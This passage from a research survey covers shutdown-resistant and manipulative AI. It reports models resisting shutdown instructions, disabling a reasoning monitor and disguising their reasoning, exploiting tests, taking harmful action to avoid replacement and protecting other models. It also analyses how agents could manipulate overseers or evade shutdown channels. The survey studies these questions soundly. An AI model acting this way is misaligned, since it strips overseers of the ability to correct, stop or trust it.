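where the Δs are the three margins from the proof. In the example they are 3, 3 and 1, so the multiplier is 5/3. If the learned score is always within 0.01 of the true one and the planner falls 0.02 short, the total error is 0.06 and the probability of failure is at most 10%. (The factor of 4 is generous. If the planner falls short as measured by the learned score, 2 is enough.)

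An error of 0.01 is small here, because the total score can range from −22 to 13. The bound also needs that accuracy in every possible situation, whereas Nayebi's abstract describes terms learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over cases. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in some rare situation, and a planner that searches for high scores may seek that situation out. Nayebi concluded in the first version that what remained was an ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, but machine learning does not ordinarily provide a guarantee over every possible situation.

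### Whether the human ends up better off

An assistant can meet all of these requirements and still do harm if its overseer approves everything. Nayebi draws on Carey and Everitt to guarantee a benefit when the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. Under those conditions, the policy of Nayebi's assistant is shutdown instructable and therefore beneficial. Shutdown instructability also requires obedience, which comes mostly from the rules of the game. Once the assistant has asked the human, it has no further move, so the human's refusal takes effect as long as the switch works.

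When learning is imperfect, the guarantee depends on *g*, the average benefit when the assistant behaves safely. The human still gains on average if the total error is at most *g* / [(*B* + *g*) × multiplier], which is 0.2 when *g* is 0.5, *B* is 1 and the multiplier is 5/3. Vigilance and harmless shutdown allow *g* to be zero, in which case the guarantee holds only if there is no error.

His version of caution is weaker than Carey and Everitt's. Theirs concerns the harm done by shutting the assistant down after it has made its first decision, while his requires only that shutdown be harmless on average in the initial state, before the assistant has done anything. The payroll assistant that makes itself indispensable meets his requirement, because the firm could have switched it off without loss on the first day. This hardly matters in the one-round game, where the assistant can only talk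 before the human answers, but it matters a great deal over many rounds. The low-impact term might then cover the problem, but only if somebody had thought to list the firm's ability to run its own payroll.

### Many rounds

In the many-round game, the assistant asks before each step and can create further agents. Nayebi meets the condition that these agents obey shutdown commands by defining the creating action so that they inherit all five terms. His theorem for this game gives much weaker guarantees than those for a single round, and its wording is the same in the July 2025 text and the newest published one, from February 2026.

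One problem is the discount factor. Replacing a single move may change everything that happens later, and the proof allows for the possibility that every later round drops from the best score to the worst. Each margin must therefore exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 when *c*ₘᵢₙ is −1. He gets this figure by letting α₄ grow, but the weights above α₄ have to grow with it. The margin for impact is less than α₄. Both α₂ and α₃ must exceed α₄, and the margin for waiting can match the margin for impact only if α₁ is about twice α₄ or more. The sum in brackets then comes to at least 5α₄, so the condition requires

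α₄ > 10α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

This holds only if γ is below 1/11, meaning the assistant values the next round less than one-eleventh as much as the present one. With the weights 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, γ has to be below 1/45.

He suggests clipping the rewards for higher discount factors, but this cannot work when γ is 1/2 or more. If clipping keeps every round's score between −*b* and *b*, no margin can exceed 2*b*, and the required margin is already more than 2*b* at γ = 1/2.

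The restriction seems to come from the method of proof and not from the objective. Nayebi corrects one move and lets the assistant carry on as before. Suppose one instead compares a policy that breaks a rule with one that plays safe from that round onwards. The safe policy gets full marks on all four safety terms in every later round, so the rule-breaker can catch up only through benefit, by at most 2*B*α₅ per round. Acting unasked is then never worthwhile if

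α₁ > *B*α₅ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, with *B* and α₅ equal to 1, α₁ must exceed 100. Under similar conditions, α₃ must exceed 100 and α₄ must exceed 200. Large enough weights therefore work for any discount factor below 1, as long as the assistant always has a move with no impact, such as proposing to do nothing.

Errors are a more serious problem at low discount factors. For *T* rounds, the bound on the probability of failure includes the multiplier

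1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1)

At γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the multiplier is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421. Even if the other factors were 1, the total error would have to be below about 0.0000006 to keep the probability of failure under 10%. The multiplier is this large because the fifth round has only 1/160,000 of the first round's weight in the assistant's total, so a planner can misbehave in that round and lose almost nothing. Nayebi correctly describes the failure probability as growing in proportion to the error, but the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is only about 5, which is another reason to prefer a proof that permits high discount factors.

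The guarantee of benefit has a different flaw. It requires *g*, here the lowest expected benefit in any safe round, to be at least *B*, the most that any round can be worth. This is possible only if every safe round goes as well as possible, and even then the formula for the permitted error gives zero. This happens because the proof compares the assistant with immediate shutdown and allows shutdown to be worth as much as *B* in every round. If shutdown is worth zero in every round, the same argument proves that the human gains on average as long as the probability of failure is at most *g*/(*B* + *g*), as in the one-round game.

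Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. He proves that, while the assistant behaves safely, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ in *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2*T*). For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this limit is 0.996. The probability of losing control is then, as he puts it, strictly bounded away from 1, but a limit this close to 1 gives little reassurance.

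### Checking an agent that somebody has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five terms, so Nayebi asks whether a test could determine if an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules. No program can do this for every agent and every environment, because an agent can be built to misbehave if and only if a given program finishes running, and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. He extends the result to verifiers that use existing oversight methods, such as debate between AI systems. These results concern arbitrary agents, so designers may still be able to prove things about one they have built to be checkable. Testing is feasible over a limited number of steps. The tester runs the agent many times and counts the violations, and the check need not reveal the agent's weights or its users' data. The test in Nayebi's proof declares an agent safe if the estimated frequency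 of violations is below a quarter, although his definition of safety requires it to be zero. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. A lower threshold and more runs would catch that agent, but no finite number of runs can rule out sufficiently rare violations.

### From the proofs to a working system

Nayebi called the work the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility in July 2025 and the "first complete formal solution" in the off-switch game that November. In the July version, Nayebi suggested how to build each term into a language model. Deference would be measured by the probability that the model produces its stop token, the symbol that ends its output, truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy, and benefit by an ordinary reward learned from human feedback. Some of these measures are imprecise. A model that stops writing has not necessarily asked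 for permission, and a model that does well on general-knowledge questions may still misdescribe its own plan. In the newer version, Nayebi dropped the list and wrote that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models. How to learn the five terms is left to future work, and neither version includes an experiment.

Other researchers have said little about the framework. *The Oversight Game* accepts that the framework provably satisfies the criteria for corrigibility. In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hudson says that the existing literature does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. If that judgement extends to the five-term objective, the objection is more likely to be to its competitiveness than to its corrigibility. For the objective to be competitive, firms would have to prefer an assistant that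 asks before every step and turns down any amount of benefit to avoid a side effect on its list.

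## Making the assistant indifferent to shutdown, or giving it a different goal

The five-term objective makes an assistant defer by giving deference a higher value than anything the assistant could gain by acting alone, and constrained optimisation does so by ruling out the alternatives. A designer can also change what shutdown is worth to the agent, so that it gains nothing by resisting. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a guard ready to set off explosives with a detonator. The guard offers little protection, because a clever enough AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

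### Paying the agent for being switched off

Suppose an agent has a job worth 10 according to its goal, and its operators have a 40% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, block it, or misbehave to provoke a press. Blocking lowers the chance of a press to 10% and provoking raises it to 90%, but either action loses the agent work worth 1.

| Agent's action | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | Adjusted payment |
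|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Blocks the button | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provokes a press | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent blocks the button if shutdown is worth nothing to it, and provokes a press if shutdown is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough payoff for shutdown always makes blocking worthwhile, and a high enough one makes provoking a press worthwhile. A payoff of exactly 10 would prevent both here, but the right payoff changes with the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by being switched off.

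They therefore let the payment adjust. Write *U*_N for the agent's normal goal and *U*_S for a goal that rewards shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets *U*_S plus

*f* = E[*U*_N | no press] − E[*U*_S | press]

where both averages depend on what the agent did before the press. The agent then expects the same total whether or not the press comes, so it won't give up any work to change the odds. Once the press has come, *f* is fixed. The agent can raise its total only by doing well on *U*_S, which means shutting down.

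The same correction term, *f*, removes any reason to prepare for shutdown. For the agent that writes control software for heavy machinery, adding a stop command might lower its total by 0.1 in lost work. If it leaves the command out and the button is pressed, the machinery runs on and *U*_S falls to −1,000, but *f* rises to 1,010, so the total is still 10. With the stop command, the total is only 9.9, so the agent leaves it out. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopaedia article on the method, attributes the fault to the minus sign in front of *U*_S, which makes *f* larger when the shutdown goal is damaged. An agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function either.

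An indifferent agent may also arrange for its own button to be pressed when things go badly. Before the press, it maximises E[*U*_N | no press], so it counts only the cases in which nobody stops it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, "no press" implies heads, and the plan scores 10. In Arbital's version, an asteroid is approaching Earth. The agent arranges to press its button if the asteroid hits, and plans as though this made a hit less likely.

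A vigilant human can have the same effect as the mechanical arm. Suppose the normal goal is the human's true benefit, and the agent can choose between a safe action worth 0.9 and a gamble worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. The human would stop the gamble whenever it was about to do harm, so its true value is 0.7, and an ordinary benefit maximiser picks the safe action. The indifferent agent ignores the cases in which she intervenes, so it values the gamble at 1 and takes it. Here indifference makes the agent safe to interrupt but lowers the benefit she can expect from it.

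Some learning algorithms are indifferent to interruption without a compensating reward. Arbital describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates a situation's value from the best move available in it. Interruptions don't change which move is best, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. An agent using a related algorithm, SARSA, learns from the moves it actually makes and may come to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to the algorithm corrects this. These results cover only agents that can't modify themselves.

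### Treating the request as set from outside

Soares and colleagues suggest that the coin trick might disappear if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause instead of what they are correlated with. Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) examines such an agent. A hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. On one of two equally rare results, a mechanism holds the button up, and on the other it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's score counts only the rare results, using its normal goal when the button is held up and the shutdown goal when it is pushed down. In those cases nothing the agent or anyone else does affects the button, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it.

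Carey and Everitt write this *causal indifference* without the die. The agent maximises

E[*R*_N | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*_S | do(*H* = 0)]

where *R*_N is its normal reward, *R*_S is its reward for shutting down, and do(…) again sets the human's request regardless of what she would have said. The coin trick now fails, because setting the request to "continue" has no effect on the coin, and watching the toss scores 5 with or without the arm.

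The agent also prepares for shutdown, because half of its score comes from a world in which the request arrives. Leaving the stop command out of the machinery scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, because no compensating term increases to offset the damage. Including it scores 9.9 + 0 = 9.9.

However, the agent now plans for worlds that hardly ever occur, and Taylor shows that this leads it to accept bad bets. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an operator pushes the button. The normal goal counts only worlds where the button doesn't go down, so the agent plans as though there were a 30% chance that she pushes it and it jams. If the agent values money, it would pay almost 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if that happens, even though the button almost never jams.

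Taylor's other objection is more serious. If people push the button and it doesn't work, they will try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs. That would hurt the agent's normal goal in exactly the worlds it cares about, so it has a reason to manipulate people in advance into not using force when the button fails. One possible fix is to tell people never to use force, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic, and is unsure whether any version of indifference avoids the problem.

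Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to inform anyone. In both halves of the score, the human's request is already settled, so nothing she learns can change it. An assistant that knows that moving her files is risky has no reason to hide this to prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to warn her, and writing the warning takes time.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable policy if some obedient policy exists, the penalty for continuing to run after a shutdown request is large enough, and the best-scoring policies already keep the human vigilant and shutdown harmless. They therefore derive only obedience, since vigilance and caution are assumed. Their result for utility indifference also requires that the agent is still able to obey after any first action it takes, and the proof covers only requests that the human actually makes.

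### An example in which both methods choose manipulation

Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the assumption about vigilance fails. An AI system first decides whether to manipulate its user, then whether to shut down. Half of users want it to continue and half want it to shut down. Users ask for what they want unless the system manipulates them, in which case some who want shutdown fail to ask for it. Each such failure reduces the user's utility by 4.

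Under both methods, the agent manipulates people and then obeys them. The causally indifferent agent gets its maximum score of γ + 1 + β by manipulating, where γ is a bonus that manipulation earns under the normal reward, 1 is the reward for continuing when told to continue, and β is the reward for stopping when told to stop. Honesty earns 1 + β, so the agent manipulates whenever γ is positive. Indifference removes the motive to manipulate people to avoid shutdown, but not other motives, such as earning this bonus. For example, a chatbot might flatter people because flattery lengthens conversations, and leave them less able to judge when to stop it.

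Carey and Everitt put the user's expected benefit at −1/4, which is worse than shutdown. One set of payoffs that gives this total has manipulation silencing half of the users who want shutdown, a welcome run worth +1.5 and shutdown worth 0:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25

An honest, obedient system would earn 0.75 with the same payoffs.

In this example, replacing the normal reward with the user's true benefit gives an agent with utility indifference a reason to be honest. If the agent is honest, everyone who tells it to continue wants it to, and continuing is worth 1.5. If it manipulates users, a third of those who say "continue" would rather it stopped, and the average value of continuing falls to −1/3.

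Manipulating the user doesn't help an agent with causal indifference. Setting the request to "continue" reveals nothing about what she wants, so continuing is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.25 whether or not the agent manipulated her. The agent does better by shutting down, even when she tells it to continue. In the off-switch game, the assistant waited because the human's decision gave it information about her interests. Causal indifference discards that information, so it fits poorly with an objective based on benefit.

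### Converting a goal into one that accepts updates

Hudson proposed the *corrigibility transformation* in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It converts nearly any goal into a version that leads an AI to accept changes, including shutdown, when people send them through designated channels.

The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without setting back its goal. An agent that can refuse this way has no reason to use resources to block requests. A separate predictor then estimates, for each action, how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused updates. The agent receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and disregards all later rewards. It gets the same estimate whether it actually refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting.

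In Hudson's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to the side disables that tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refusing requests | 10 | 10 |
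| Go straight there, accepting requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refusing requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accepting requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed goal favours going straight to the target and accepting a request if one comes. The coin trick doesn't work on this agent because the predictor assumes the agent refuses the request, so pressing its own button on tails changes nothing.

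Hudson claims that the basic version meets all of Soares and colleagues' conditions except the one on creating further agents. An extension covers that condition by letting the agent refuse updates to its descendants too, and by penalising any action that creates an agent without the same property. This assumes that designers can list those actions, and Hudson leaves a full definition of them to later work. Hudson also proves that performance doesn't suffer before the first request, provided that the agent's surroundings respond to its actions and not to its goal.

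In a grid experiment based on this example, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training, extra rewards for updates and hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In another experiment, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformation came closest to the intended policy, but a large reward for updates did about as well.

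Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it in only 1.0% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases, because the goal was still to pass the tests. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but it doesn't test whether training on that goal would instil it.

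The protection covers only the designated channels. The first grid experiment had a designated shutdown tile and an undesignated one, and the intended behaviour included disabling the undesignated one. Someone who pulls out the plug may be using a channel that nobody thought to designate. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage blocking a channel when blocking has no downside for the assistant, so designers have to make sure that it has one.

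Hudson relies on the original goal to make the assistant inform the human and keep shutdown harmless, but the predictor scores every action as though the agent will refuse to stop. Suppose the payroll assistant that nobody else can replace could write a handover guide. The guide would help the firm only if the assistant shut down, so it earns no credit under an original goal of maximising the firm's benefit. The designer would have to reward the guide directly. Disclosure raises a similar problem. An assistant rewarded for each completed file move has no reason to hide a risk, since its score is calculated as though the move will go ahead anyway, but it also has no reason to spend time explaining the risk.

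### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Thorstad explains the theorem behind this proposal. Under six assumptions about how agents choose, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it. An agent with no preference either way avoids both results.

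Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but someone who has no preference between a career in law and one in medicine may still have none if the law job pays £100 more. Thornley wants the agent to lack a preference between shorter and longer runs in this way, so that a little extra reward for running longer isn't a reason to resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that such an agent would still pursue its goals well for any given run length, but wouldn't spend resources to make one length more likely than another.

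Thornley and colleagues train for this with a reward called DReST, which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Over many rounds, the agent does best by mixing lengths at random and doing as well as it can within each. They score it on two measures:

- Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the history has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0.
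- Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l* / most coins available at length *l*).

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. Suppose a robot can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one, and can press a button to get the long run. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half of the time and averages 1.5, yet both get a perfect usefulness score of 1. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to somebody who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

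In this example the ordinary agent collects more by postponing its own shutdown. Thornley's proposal is meant to remove that behaviour, so some loss is intended. The objection is stronger when running longer is harmless, as when a robot must recharge to finish a job its owner wants done. If recharging counts as lengthening the history, the robot recharges only some of the time. Thorstad notes that the researchers know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

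Hudson also worries that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Even if the command fails only once in a million times, an agent that plans separately for each length of history gives full weight to doing well in the long history where the command fails. It may prepare for that history while people believe they are switching it off.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the training from simple grid agents to neural networks and language models. On new grids, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers then tested language models in a new setting where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. One version of the paper reports that the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from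 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

The second pair of figures makes the result look better than it is. An option with a probability of 0.30 is rarely the most likely one, but a model that picks it 30% of the time still often gives something up to influence its shutdown, which an agent of the kind Thornley describes would never do. A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that covers four models reports that the share of such answers was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after conventional training. The gap was 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown brought little gain. The training clearly reduces this behaviour, even in a setting the models hadn't trained on, but much of it remains.

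### An agent that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to try to survive, and its designers could perhaps give it this goal with ordinary reinforcement learning. The goal also lets designers set trip wires. If they put shutdown behind a barrier that only a dangerous ability could overcome, an agent that gets through reveals that ability and switches itself off.

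*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent designed earlier by Martin and colleagues, which heads for a "death" state it can't leave and shuts down as soon as it can. To get useful work out of such an agent, designers have to keep the switch out of its reach and make shutdown the reward for finishing a task.

Soares and colleagues' worry about deliberate damage applies here. Suppose the owner switches the agent off 90% of the time when it finishes its work, and 99% of the time when it starts wrecking the office. An agent that cares only about shutdown will wreck the office. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. One way would be to make honest work the surest route to shutdown, for instance by unlocking the switch automatically when the task is complete. This works only as long as the agent can't find a surer route,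 and a more capable agent will have more routes to try.

The goal also leaves out the owner's benefit. She benefits only as far as the tasks she sets are good for her. The agent will tell her whatever makes a shutdown more likely, so it has no reason to hide faults in its work and some reason to invent them.

### How the remedies compare

The table sets each remedy against four ways in which an assistant can escape control.

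| Remedy | Disabling the switch | Ignoring the request | Keeping the human uninformed | Making shutdown costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Usually no gain from disabling it, but none from maintaining it | Excluded if the agent can still shut down | Not excluded | Not excluded; the payment covers the damage |
| Causal indifference | Excluded for the button, but not for other means of stopping the agent | Excluded if the penalty is large enough | Not excluded | Excluded only if the shutdown goal counts the cost |
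| Corrigibility transformation | Excluded for designated channels if disabling them costs something | Excluded for designated channels | Left to the original goal | Left to the original goal |
| Equal-length preferences | The agent won't pay to do it, but may if it is free | The agent won't pay to do it, but may if it is free | Excluded only as a costly way to avoid shutdown | Excluded only as a costly way to avoid shutdown |
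| Shutdown-seeking AI | Excluded | Excluded | No reason to hide faults, but a reason to invent them | No reason to deter shutdown, but a reason to do harm until it comes |

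## What tests of language models can and cannot show

The proofs behind these remedies concern agents whose goals somebody has written down. A language model's goals, if it has any, come from training, and nobody can read them directly. Researchers have instead given models a task, warned them that they would be shut down before finishing it, and counted how often the models allowed the shutdown.

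### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, released its first results in May 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic worked through simple maths questions. After finishing three, each model was shown a notice that requesting another would turn off the machine. When the prompt also told the models to allow the shutdown, every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied, but some OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it.

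Critics blamed the models' resistance to shutdown on poor training incentives and ambiguous instructions. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade then wrote a stricter prompt, and resistance mostly fell but did not disappear.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the full study in 2026. They tested thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. According to the figures Thorstad gives, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about allowing shutdown. A request in the user's prompt to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if that interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that this instruction took priority over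 all others.

An instruction to allow shutdown is the nearest practical counterpart to adding a safety condition to a task objective. The instruction had little effect on Grok 4 until the prompt ranked it above the task, much as a reward for deference works only if it exceeds any reward the task can offer. The comparison is loose because a sentence in a prompt has no fixed weight, and its effect can even depend on where it appears. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. With the instruction in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs.

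Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. This is true of the runs with an instruction in the user's prompt, but not of the runs with no instruction. The figure for o4-mini also counts against his claim. His other cautions are stronger. This was one study of one task, and nothing harmful depended on the outcome.

### Reruns with clearer instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the experiment at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

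| Instructions and timing | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no mention of allowing shutdown | 7% |
| The same, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates resistance to shutdown because the test counted a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. A model that paused to submit its answers failed, even if it did nothing to the shutdown mechanism. The rates are therefore not comparable with Palisade's.

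OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. But Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the experiment. Evidently, two prompts that a person might read as equivalent can produce different compliance rates.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication using Palisade's code and its looser measure. The model o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, and in none when the wording was modelled on DeepMind's.

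A model that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it has no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 100 runs, it could be as high as about 3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more runs, or a modified set-up, might bring resistance back.

### Finishing the task, confusion or self-preservation

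A model might resist shutdown because it is trying to finish its task, because it can't tell which of two instructions takes priority, or because it values its own survival. The last two rows of the table test the third explanation. A model that valued survival should resist more when a replacement is waiting and should still resist once its work is done, but Gemini did neither. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a mild one that clear instructions could override.

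The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because both require an unfinished task, and stating the priorities removes both. Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the confusion explanation. In 33% of the runs where the model did not comply at once, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Adding an instruction to comply left fewer failures, and 89% of those included the same speculation.

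One critic replied that the original instructions were clear enough. On this view, the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but for now explicit instructions have more influence on its behaviour. A defender of the DeepMind analysis distinguished this narrow reasoning about one assigned task from a tendency to avoid shutdown whatever the task. Both sides can explain every rate in the table. They disagree about what to expect from more capable models, and about whether instructions would still override a goal that came from training rather than the prompt.

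Evidence for self-preservation comes from other experiments. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most models took harmful action to prevent this, even when the prompt gave them no explicit goal and they read that their replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers suspected that the causes were a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario.

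Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that later Google DeepMind research traced such findings largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Such prompts can't explain the results of trials in which the prompt set no goal. The article also describes Berkeley research in which models acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. Neither an assigned task nor self-preservation obviously explains this behaviour.

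### Tests of 2026 models

A model that ignores a request to stop may doubt that the request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore let models check a request's digital signature. The researchers took recordings of software agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and noted the model's response. They ran 63,000 trials, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings and ten insertion points.

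Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the SWE-bench Verified programming tasks, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 programming tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The next table covers Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate test with no signature check. In that test, the request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read, and stopping was the wrong response.

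| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stops for a hidden request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, Gemini has a much lower rate of non-compliance than Fable 5, but it also stops for nearly anyone (last column). A low rate is reassuring only if the model can also tell its operator from a stranger.

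Doubt about authority does not explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. Some models treated a budget warning, which was an instruction to stop, as a reason to hurry. However, stated reasons may not be the real ones, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified included no reason. The scoring was also strict, since in 18.5% of the annotated non-compliant responses from developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

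Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests whether an agent complies with a shutdown request, not whether it prevents one. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would get a perfect score. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the test measures obedience but not vigilance.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how likely transcripts were to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts had average scores of about 0.95 or more. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

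### Why these results do not test the theorems

The theorems about the off switch apply only to an agent that maximises the human's expected benefit and holds certain beliefs about her. Nobody knows what objective a trained model pursues, so testing whether it resists shutdown can neither confirm nor refute them. The model may resist because it has some other objective, or comply just because it is following instructions.

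In Palisade's test, the shutdown came automatically after a set number of problems, and no person had reviewed the model's work and judged it inadequate. As with the lightning strike in the off-switch game, a benefit maximiser might therefore resist if it thought the user wanted her answers. If instructed to allow shutdown, the same agent would comply, because the instruction is evidence that she prefers the shutdown to the answers. Palisade found this pattern in GPT-5, but one would also expect it from a model that finishes its tasks unless told otherwise.

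A model's ability to work out the incentive against shutdown is also poor evidence of the model's own goals. *The Veto Variable* reports a test in which eight models read a description of an agent that had a settled goal and that people could override. Each model was asked ten times what followed from the description, and 79 of the 80 attempts produced an answer. Six of the eight models concluded in most of their answers that the agent had reason to make an override less likely or less damaging, whatever its goal. According to the paper, this shows nothing about what any deployed system wants. A person can likewise explain why the coffee robot would disable its switch without wanting to do the same.

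### A test of the off-switch predictions

A more informative experiment would vary the quantities that the theory says should matter. Suppose an assistant can act, ask or drop a proposal worth +1 or −1 to the user. The experimenter varies how likely the proposal is to help and how often the user errs. With no cost of asking, a benefit maximiser should make these choices:

| Probability that the action helps | User errs 5% of the time | User errs 20% of the time | User errs 40% of the time |
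|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 70% | Ask | Ask | Act |
| 90% | Ask | Act | Act |

The assistant should stop asking once the user is more likely to be wrong than it is. A model that always defers would ask in all nine cells, and one that aims only to finish tasks would act without asking in all nine. The stepped pattern in the table would be evidence that the model weighs its own judgement against the user's. It would also be cause for concern, because in the bottom row a confident assistant acts without asking a user who is right four times out of five.

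A sharper test varies what the user knows while keeping the assistant's information the same. In Garber and colleagues' game with three versions of an operating system, letting the user see her full version number should halve how often the assistant asks. A model that simply asked whenever it was unsure would ask equally often in both conditions.

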